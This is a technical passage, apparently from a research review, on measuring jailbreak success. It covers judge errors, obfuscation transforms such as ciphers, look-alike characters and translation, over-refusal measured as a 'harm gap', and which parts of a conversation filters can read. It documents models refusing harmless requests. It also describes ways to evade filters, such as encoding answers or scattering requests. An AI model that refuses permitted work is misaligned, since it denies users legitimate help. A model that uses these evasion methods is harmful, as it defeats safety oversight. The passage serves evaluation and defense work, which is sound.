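| False-negative rate | 15% | 90% |
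| False-positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 170 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Observed rate | 25% | 3.6% |

The model behaves the same way in both columns, but a tester would conclude that it is about seven times safer when it answers in code.

Judge errors also hide differences between models. If another model had a true rate of 60%, the two models would score 25% and 55% with plain answers, but 3.6% and 6.8% with undecoded ones. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 10% with plain answers.

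A tester who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models. The estimator recovers the 20% in both columns, but much less reliably in the second, where the denominator is only 0.08. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes that estimate by 12.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for plain answers. Decoding the answers before judging them is much better than correcting the rate afterwards.

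If the judge flags nothing, the measured rate of zero can't be corrected for the judge's errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, points out that without separate human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true rate.

Real error rates can be close to those in the invented plain-answer column. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) tested attacks on a model that takes spoken input, and its judge had a false-positive rate of 9.5% and a false-negative rate of 13.1%. The correction raised the attack success rate from 76.7% to about 87% (roughly 83% to 95%). The false-positive rate is based on only two mistakes among the 21 answers that the human labeler considered harmless.

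That correction applied only to answers from the full attack. A tester comparing placements needs human labels for a sample of answers from each placement, because error rates measured on plain answers can't be used to correct scores for decoded answers.

False positives also accumulate when each request gets several attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in K harmless answers is 1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% false-positive rate with 50 attempts per request would produce an apparent success rate of 39.5% without any harmful answers. With the 10% rate from the invented example, trying four transforms and counting any success would give 34%.

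### Translating answers before scoring

Translating an answer before scoring can change its label. Nawal and colleagues had a judge label answers in lower-resource languages twice, once in the original language and once after machine translation into English. The two labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers, depending on the experiment and language. When they added a second translation program for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels matched for only 60.3% to 85.5% of answers. The choice of translator affects many individual labels, although disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall success rate.

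Judging answers in their original language can also produce errors. Nawal and colleagues asked native speakers to score 400 answers in each of three languages. The judge model, GPT-4o, gave the same score as the native speakers for 85% of the answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) also used GPT-4o and left the answers untranslated because preliminary tests had found this more accurate than translating them first. This may not hold for languages in which the judge model performs poorly.

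Marx and Dunaiski translated answers into English for scoring and acknowledge that this may have distorted the answers' meaning. They also removed many conversations whose translations fell below their quality threshold. This should make the remaining scores more reliable, but the conversations they kept may not represent the full set.

Translation errors can make safe answers look unsafe. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small safety classifier labeled 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) in five languages as unsafe after translation into English, but none of 75 English answers. The results would look the same if every answer was safe and translation raised the classifier's false-positive rate to 9.3%. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate translation and classifier errors from real safety failures.

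A request's meaning can also change before the target model sees it. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote requests in classical Chinese. In one case it turned the name of a pesticide into a word for a sunshade, and the target answered about parasols. About a quarter of the supposed rewrites were refusals from the rewriting model. A judge could correctly label every resulting answer as harmless, but the low success rate would reflect the bad rewriting.

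### Counting a repeated request as harmful

A target model may repeat the harmful request without answering it, and whether this counts as a success depends on the judge's criteria. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this by scoring the same stored answers with two judges. The first was WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads the prompt with the answer and flags harmful content or intent. The second was GPT-5-mini, which used HarmBench's instructions to check whether the answer fulfills the harmful request.

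The main disguise turned each request into a code-completion task. A target can complete this code, and repeat the words of the request in doing so, without giving any harmful help. The other disguise randomly scrambled and altered characters. The table gives success rates for single answers. Some targets were protected by a defense, either SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the prompt several times, or SAGE, which prompts the target to check the request for harm before answering.

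| Target and defense | Disguise | GPT-5-mini | WildGuard | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | Code task | 49.95% | 69.53% | +39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SemanticSmooth | Code task | 32.55% | 54.82% | +68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE | Code task | 1.77% | 1.16% | −34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | Altered characters | 11.32% | 22.40% | +98% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SemanticSmooth | Altered characters | 1.90% | 18.15% | +855% |

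Zhang and colleagues report that WildGuard inflated apparent success on encoding and code attacks by 41–68%, without saying whether they mean percentage points or relative increases. They almost certainly mean relative increases, because the largest difference for single answers is 22.3 points, from 32.55% to 54.82%, which is a relative increase of 68%. Even when each request got 100 attempts and any success counted, the largest difference on code tasks was 40 points. Some cases in the table fall outside the 41–68% range.

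WildGuard gave a higher success rate than GPT-5-mini in 26 of the 31 combinations of target, defense and disguise. On average, its rates were 9.4 points higher for code tasks and 4.9 points higher for altered characters. Using WildGuard instead of GPT-5-mini would therefore have increased the measured advantage of the code disguise by about 4.5 points. The difference between the two scorers was especially large with SemanticSmooth because that defense's output restates the request.

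GPT-5-mini isn't a perfect reference either. It agreed moderately well with a single human labeler on 100 answers from an earlier project (Cohen's kappa of 0.68), but none of those answers came from the targets in this study.

Testers can reduce this error by changing the judge's instructions. *Blind, Not Weak* adds a rule to HarmBench's instructions that an answer doesn't count if it only quotes or restates the request. Testers should also check for failed calls to the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that the HarmBench evaluator scores a failed call as "safe", so an interrupted connection can look like a successful defense.

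### Counting every answer that isn't a refusal

Early jailbreak studies often counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it also counts misunderstandings, irrelevant answers and nonsense as successes. Obfuscation transforms make all of these more common.

Of the eight attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, translation was the most successful under this method but the least successful under the stricter judge. They reviewed one model's final answers to the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task. They didn't check the stricter judge against independent human labels, so its 2.7% may be too low, but the review confirms that 96.0% was far too high.

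Counting invalid answers as successful jailbreaks can raise the measured success rate much more in one language than in another. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as safe, unsafe or invalid. It labeled 9 of 314 English answers as unsafe (3%) and none as invalid. For Swahili, it labeled 129 of 311 answers as unsafe (41%) and another 94 as invalid. Counting the invalid answers as successes too would raise the Swahili rate to 72% but leave the English rate at 3%, making the gap between the languages look much larger.

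### How accurate are current judges?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate ÷ true rate |
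|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini with written instructions | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with written instructions | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with written instructions | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 |

If the true rate were 50%, these judges would report rates from about 3% to 58% for the same answers. The three worst judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models may do much better.

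Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not false negatives, so it helps with the HarmBench classifier but makes the rate from a judge with low recall even less accurate. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. In the invented example, the plain-answer judge has a precision of 68%, which would fall to 15% if only 2% of answers were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same. Precision measured on a set with many successful jailbreaks therefore can't be reused for a model that rarely complies.

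Gao's setup also cut answers to their first 512 tokens before scoring. This could lower the measured success rate in transformed tests, where the model may first decode or repeat the request and give the harmful content only after the cutoff.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled answers. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

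Another evaluator, JailbreakBench, makes errors that partly cancel out on one of Mu's sets. The set has 330 answers, all non-refusals, and human labelers considered 73 of them (22%) successful. JailbreakBench's published scores imply that it flagged 85 (26%) as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its success rate would be close to the labelers' even though it misjudged 48 answers. A different transform might change only one kind of error and leave the measured rate much further from the true one.

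Both of Mu's sets are in English, and each came from researchers who had also developed one of the evaluators. These sets can't show which evaluator would work best on translated or badly decoded answers.

Automated judges may be less accurate on answers from attacked models than on the examples used to validate the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By its counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Other judges did little better than chance on balanced samples of these answers. The test is unusually hard because using only flagged answers leaves out the many obvious refusals that judges label correctly. But the study also found that false positives accounted for much of the apparent success of an attack that used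 random character changes and many attempts.

Comparisons between conditions can be more reliable than the success rates themselves. In the decoy-image study, Zhang and colleagues scored the same stored answers with four judges. On code-completion tasks, the success rates differed between judges by a factor of two to four, mainly because the judges scored unfinished code with no working harmful content differently. Yet under all four judges, adding an unrelated image lowered the success rate when a particular defense was active.

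This is reassuring only if a judge makes similar errors in both conditions. That assumption could easily be wrong when one placement produces plain answers and the other produces coded answers, since the judge may read one kind much better than the other.

### When a harmful answer is useless

A model can try to comply and still give an answer that wouldn't help an attacker. Researchers introduced the evaluator StrongREJECT in 2024 to deal with such "empty" jailbreaks. It gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are:

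score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so this answer would count, but an answer rated 3 for both would not.

A convincing answer can still be wrong, especially if the model has misread the request or made mistakes while encoding its reply. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could compare accuracy with and without a jailbreak. In mathematics, some jailbreaks got past the refusals but lowered accuracy by up to 92%.

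Obfuscation can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without obfuscation, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. A success rate that counted only whether the model was willing to answer would not reflect this drop in accuracy.

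Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers for both the request and the answer. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. In a review of answers from three models, better decoding was associated with higher accuracy, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

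Across all the models, accuracy also fell more on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning (21.8%), than on a test that mainly requires recalling biology facts (12.0%). The loss may be larger in an ordinary automated test, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the model for each jailbreak and kept the best result. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure how well a model can write long, accurate instructions in code.

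When a harmful request has no known correct answer, testers can compare the model's answer with one from an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues had a model write criteria for each question, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many as the unprotected model's answer did. This excludes vague or garbled answers that a simple yes-or-no judge might count as harmful.

How detailed an answer must be to count as a success can change the measured rate as much as the choice of judge. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, using the code disguise against models protected by SAGE. At least one attempt succeeded for 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. When they counted only answers with specific, usable details, the numbers fell to 24, 8 and 1.

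## Does a high refusal rate on transformed requests show that a model is safe?

A high refusal rate on transformed requests doesn't show that a model recognized the harm in them, because the model may be refusing everything written that way. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike characters, but it also refused 99% of harmless requests written the same way.

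Most tests of disguised requests can't detect this, because they send only harmful ones. The researchers checked 11 papers on these attacks and found that nine sent no harmless requests through the disguise. Wei and colleagues sent a single harmless prompt with each attack. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reworded 50 harmful requests to make them harmless, kept the alarming words, and encoded the results with five ciphers. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a later version of that study found that up to 40% of these requests were wrongly flagged as unsafe on one model. Without results for the same requests in plaintext, it's hard to tell how much of that 40% the cipher caused.

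### Matched requests and the harm gap

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* takes its requests from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public collection that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. In one pair, the harmful request is about running a fake charity, and the harmless one asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations. A model that refuses only the harmful request must be responding to more than the topic.

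The harm gap measures how well a model separates the two kinds of request:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

A model has a harm gap of 100 percentage points if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and a gap of zero if it refuses both kinds equally often.

The harmless requests need checking too. Chao and colleagues warn that some of theirs are borderline, and that AI companies may disagree about whether a model should refuse them. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) paired harmful and harmless requests in the same role-play scenarios, but one "harmless" request was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the measured effects by at most 0.81 percentage points.

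The main transform replaces up to 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. A person can read the result as ordinary English, but the model receives different tokens. The table shows a harmless request under each of the three conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | How do I bake apples? |
| Template only | A one-line notice that the request is encoded in look-alike characters, then: How do I bake apples? |
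| Template and transform | The same notice, then: Ноw dо I bаkе аррlеѕ? |

### Similar refusal rates, different harm gaps

The table gives refusal rates for plaintext and for the template with transformed text. Each rate is based on 100 requests, and the harm gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Plaintext: harmful | Plaintext: harmless | Harm gap | Look-alike: harmful | Look-alike: harmless | Harm gap |
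|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

In plaintext, Llama refuses 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. Qwen's gap is almost the same, at 81 points (92% and 11%). With look-alike characters, Llama refuses 99% of both kinds of request, so its gap falls to 0, while Qwen refuses 91% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, a gap of 61 points. A tester who looked only at the harmful requests would conclude that Llama was slightly safer, because it refused 99% of them and Qwen refused 91%.

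Across the four models, refusal rates for harmful requests differ by up to 57 points in plaintext but only 8 points with look-alike characters. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. The remaining difference is probably real (p = 0.03), but it's too small to be much use for ranking models. For harmless requests, the range grows from 15 points to 69.

Mistral's results are especially easy to misread as a gain in safety, because it refused more of both harmful and harmless requests when they were disguised. Its refusal rate rose from 38% to 91% for harmful requests, but it rose even more for harmless ones, from 1% to 63%. Its harm gap therefore fell by 9 points, though this fall could be due to chance, unlike the falls on the other three models.

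Poor comprehension doesn't explain these results. When the researchers asked the models to decode and restate the requests, the models understood 88% to 98% of the harmful ones. Each model understood harmless requests at a rate within two percentage points of its rate for harmful ones, except Tülu, which understood 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. This difference more likely shrinks Tülu's harm gap, because the models refused almost everything in encodings they couldn't read, though the paper suggests that it could inflate the gap.

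### Why the gap isn't enough by itself

A small harm gap can also come from a model that refuses almost nothing. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models plaintext requests about protein design. Each group of three requests kept the task the same but changed the protein, from a harmless human one to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. The table compares three of the models' refusal rates on the lowest-risk and highest-risk versions.

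| Model | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

Kimi refused nearly everything and Llama 3.3 refused almost nothing, but both have gaps close to zero. So a tester needs to report both refusal rates along with the gap.

The same study shows that measuring refusals only on risky requests can miss changes between large commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused all the highest-risk requests, but Opus 4.7 also refused 76.6% of the lowest-risk ones, up from 32.9% for Opus 4.5. The gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk refusal rates therefore fell from 67.1 to 23.4 percentage points. Some of these refusals may have come from Anthropic's filters rather than the models. Even the highest-risk requests described legitimate research,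 so a larger gap shows that refusals depend more on risk, but not that each refusal was correct.

### Is the template or the transform responsible?

The template-only condition separates the effect of the template from that of the look-alike characters. The table gives harm gaps in percentage points from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plaintext | Template only | Template and transform | Lost when the template was added | Lost when the characters were also changed |
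|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

On Llama, the template accounts for 67 of the 84 points lost. The one-line notice raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 83%, even though they were still in ordinary English. On Qwen, the notice had almost no effect, and the characters account for nearly all of the loss. On Mistral, the template widened the gap by raising refusals from 37% to 60% for harmful requests and from 1% to 12% for harmless ones, although the widening could be due to chance.

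This split depends partly on the order in which the changes were made. The template had already raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests to 83%, so changing the characters could add at most another 17 points. The experiment did not test look-alike characters without the template, where they might have had a larger effect on Llama. The template-only condition also falsely describes plain English as encoded, and Llama may have been reacting to that mismatch as well as to the mention of encoding.

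The study by Wei and colleagues contains an early sign that templates alone can cause refusals. Under role-play templates, Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers, but it also refused a harmless control prompt.

This matters when comparing placements, because different placements often need different templates. In one test, a tester might tell the model that the last message is in ROT13. In another, the tester might say that the whole conversation is in ROT13 and that the answer should be too. If refusals of harmful requests rise by 20 percentage points, the cause could be the extra encoded text or the new instructions. On a model as sensitive as Llama, the instructions alone could produce the whole increase. Testing each template with a plaintext conversation would show how much the instructions contribute.

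### A second encoding gives different results

The researchers also tried Unicode's mathematical bold letters, which look like ordinary bold text but are separate characters. As before, the requests came with a template.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86% | 9% | 77 |
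| Tülu-3-8B | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 100% | 100% | Not meaningful |

Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero, and Qwen's was almost as large as in plaintext. The complete loss of Llama's gap therefore depends on the particular combination of model and encoding, and may not occur with other encodings.

Refusal rates for harmful requests also differ much more with bold letters than with look-alike characters. They range from 44% to 86% among the three models that could read the bold letters, so these rates alone can sometimes distinguish models. They still rank the models differently than the harm gap does, because Llama refused more harmful requests than Tülu but was worse at telling them apart from harmless ones.

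Mistral couldn't read the bold letters at all. A test that sent only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score.

### Training can improve the gap without changing the refusal rate

The four models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on the harm gap. The Tülu 3 models make this effect easier to study because Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) released a version after each stage of training from the same base model. The model first learns from example answers, in supervised fine-tuning, and then from comparisons between better and worse answers, in direct preference optimization. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to math problems.

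| | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext: harmful requests refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plaintext: harmless requests refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plaintext: harm gap, in points | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Look-alike: harmful requests refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alike: harmless requests refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Look-alike: harm gap, in points | 20 | 29 | 46 |

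Refusals of harmful requests in look-alike characters fell from 99 to 94 between the first and last versions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Over the same stages, the harm gap rose by 26 points (95% interval 14 to 38). A tester who sent only harmful requests would have missed this improvement and might have concluded that training had made the model slightly less safe.

The plaintext harm gap rose by 25 points, almost as much as the look-alike gap, so the difference between them barely changed, from 35 points to 34. Training made the model better at telling harmful from harmless requests in both forms, but it didn't reduce the effect of the disguise. The researchers first concluded that it had, because they had looked only at the encoded requests, and withdrew that conclusion after adding the plaintext condition.

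### Echoed text counted as a refusal

The refusals in these tables include answers that merely repeat the request or are irrelevant to it, because the researchers told the judge, GPT-5-mini, to count those as refusals. When they gave it 1,500 pieces of encoded text with no answer, it labeled all of them as refusals. Adding the encoded text to a model's actual answer changed the refusal rate by at most nine percentage points, so the problem mainly affects answers that contain only encoded text.

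Many of the answers that the judge counted as refusals were really echoes or irrelevant answers. The researchers estimated their share at 63% and 49%, using labels that two AI models from other families gave to a sample of 200 answers. A reported refusal rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the model declined 99% of the requests.

WildGuard can count the same kind of echo as a harmful answer, which would raise the attack success rate instead.

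To check whether echoes distorted the harm gap, the researchers recalculated it without them. They accepted a result only if the gap changed by less than half the width of its 95% interval. Llama's gap with look-alike characters changed by 0.2 points, well under its limit of 2.8. When they inserted invisible characters between letters, the final Tülu model's gap rose from 46 points to 69 without the echoes, and fell to 17 if every echo counted as a refusal. These results are too unstable to establish the true gap.

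This check and the readability test ruled out most of the encodings. Of the seven tried, only look-alike characters and bold letters passed both on more than one model, and none of the models could read Base64. The echo check also rejected encodings with large harm gaps more often than those with small ones, so the remaining results may exaggerate how much disguises reduce the gap.

### Do larger models also react to form?

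All four models in the main comparison have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are better at separating harmful from harmless requests in disguise. With 100 requests per condition, differences below about 15 percentage points are hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same requests they reported results on. They didn't report attack success rates because their jailbreak judge had flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to harmless plaintext requests.

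Evidence from images, rather than text transforms, suggests that the form of a request also affects larger commercial models. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to 100 harmless but risky-sounding requests about deception or harassment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the image and 63% with it. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. Claude refused 2% of clearly innocent requests with or without the image, so a tester who used only those as benign controls would have missed the effect.

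When no image was attached, adding a system message that only told Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the text raised its refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Even a neutral template may therefore need its own control.

### Is it acceptable to refuse all disguised text?

Few people ask harmless questions in Cyrillic look-alikes, so a developer might reasonably decide that refusing every request written that way has little downside. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* takes no position on this, but argues that the usual test is inadequate either way because it gives similar scores to a model with a harm gap of 61 points and a model with no gap.

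That is a good argument for changing the test, but it doesn't show that refusing everything is a bad policy. If the only goal is to stop harmful requests written in look-alike characters, Llama does well. Two other results give more reason to doubt the policy. Llama also refused most harmless requests in plain English when a template labeled them as encoded, so the problem isn't limited to disguised text. And it refused only 59% of harmful requests written in bold letters.

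Zhang and colleagues consider a similar argument for refusing more requests with images. People may attach images more often when asking about sensitive subjects, so an attachment could be a reasonable sign of risk. But a policy based on that sign shouldn't depend on the size of a blank image. On one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 54% without an image to 73% with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. Adding a blank image did lower attack success rates on a matched set of harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points.

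Refusing every request is much harder to justify for translation, because people use the languages involved every day. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how often models refused harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. A Llama model refused 25.0% of them in Amharic and 20.8% in Bengali, compared with 4.8% in Dutch. After additional multilingual safety training, the rates fell to 0.0% in Amharic, 1.1% in Bengali and 0.5% in Dutch.

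Translation doesn't always make models refuse more, though. In *TukaBench*, models often refused close to half of the harmless requests overall, but English and African languages differed more clearly in off-target answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered both harmful and harmless requests in languages with little training data. The harm gap then shrinks because the models refuse too few harmful requests. They need to refuse more of them, whereas Llama needed to refuse fewer harmless ones.

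## How does the choice affect the reported strength of defenses?

Many deployed models have separate filters that block harmful requests or answers, and which parts of the conversation a tester obfuscates determines how much those filters can read. If a test encodes only the request, the answer is usually in plain English, and an output filter may catch nearly all the harmful text the target model writes. The same filter may catch almost nothing if the tester also asks for a coded answer.

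### What each filter can read

An input filter reads only the prompt, and an output filter reads only the answer. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Papers don't always use these terms this way. For example, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defenses by the stage at which they act and uses "output guard" for filters that read the question and answer together. Testers should check which text a filter receives instead of relying on its name.

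The table shows what each filter can read without decoding when the transform is a cipher. It assumes that the input filter receives the whole conversation, although some input filters receive only the latest message.

| What the tester transforms | Input filter | Output filter | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the request | All but the disguised words | The answer | All but the disguised words |
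| Current user turn | Earlier turns | The answer | Earlier turns and the answer |
| All user turns | The assistant's earlier replies | The answer, if in English | Earlier replies, and the answer if in English |
| Whole history and current turn | No messages | The answer, if in English | The answer, if in English |
| Requested answer only | The whole prompt | Nothing | The whole prompt |
| Current user turn and requested answer | Earlier turns | Nothing | Earlier turns |
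| Whole history, current turn and requested answer | No messages | Nothing | No messages |

Because the template stays in plaintext, the input filter and the exchange classifier can also read it. If the template explains the cipher, an exchange classifier has the instructions for decoding the answer, while an output filter has only the encoded text. In the last row, the template is the only plaintext available to an exchange classifier, so the classifier has to decode the rest or flag the template itself as suspicious.

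### How a one-sided test can flatter a defense

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target model without filters gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 requests wherever the obfuscation is placed. An input filter and an output filter each block 90% of these cases when they can read the text and 5% when they can't, and their mistakes are independent.

| What the tester transforms | Left after the input filter | Left after both filters | Attack success rate |
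|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Request only | 190 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Answer only | 20 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Request and answer | 190 | about 181 | 18.1% |

A tester who encoded only the request would credit the output filter with stopping nearly all the attacks that got past the input filter, while one who encoded only the answer would credit the input filter. Both would report an attack success rate below 2%, but the two filters together block less than 10% of attacks when both the request and the answer are encoded.

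Real tests are harder to interpret because the target may be bad at writing the cipher. Suppose it gives only 40 usable harmful answers when the answer has to be in code. The filters would leave about 36 of them, for a success rate of 3.6%. That looks almost as good as the 1.9% from the request-only test, although the filters still do very little. To separate the filters from the model's poor cipher skills, the tester needs a run without filters for each placement:

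share blocked = 1 − (success rate with the defense ÷ success rate without it)

This gives about 90% for the request-only test and 10% for the test with both in code.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the input and output filters and produces a harmful answer. This is the right measure for a complete system. But a tester also needs to log each filter's decision to learn which part of the system stopped an attack.

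### An exchange classifier compared with separate filters

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two designs by paying people to attack them. The older system used separate input and output filters. The newer one used an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches, in the context of the prompt, as the model writes it.

The older system had two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, leaving no complete request for the input filter to detect. They could also have the model answer with substitutions that made sense only alongside the prompt. An exchange classifier should do better against both, because the model often reassembles a scattered request as it begins to answer, and the prompt helps explain the substitutions. The advantage may be smaller for an encoding like Base64, which a filter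 can decode without the prompt.

Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as serious if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The table also includes two later systems, and lists compute relative to the separate filters.

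| System | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% |

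The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate filters, but chance could explain the difference. If both systems had the same underlying rate, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would come from the exchange classifier's queries about 25% of the time.

Methods that got answers to all eight questions also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. Participants found four against the separate filters and reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The gap is large, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single discovery.

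The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers, but the two models may differ in how often they refuse and how well they write disguised answers. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the answer than the old output filter did, which is why it took 50% more compute. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the larger model rather than from seeing the prompt and answer together.

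Participants could choose which parts of a conversation to disguise, and the results don't separate attacks by which parts were disguised. The results measure how hard it is to find any method that works. An automated test with one fixed transform measures how well that transform works, so a low success rate doesn't imply that people would find the system equally hard to break.

### The two later systems

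The two-stage system uses less computation because a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Participants found serious vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as with the single exchange classifier, and no method got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the paid program did find methods that worked broadly against the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paid program's failure to find such a method therefore depended partly on who was looking and what tools they used.

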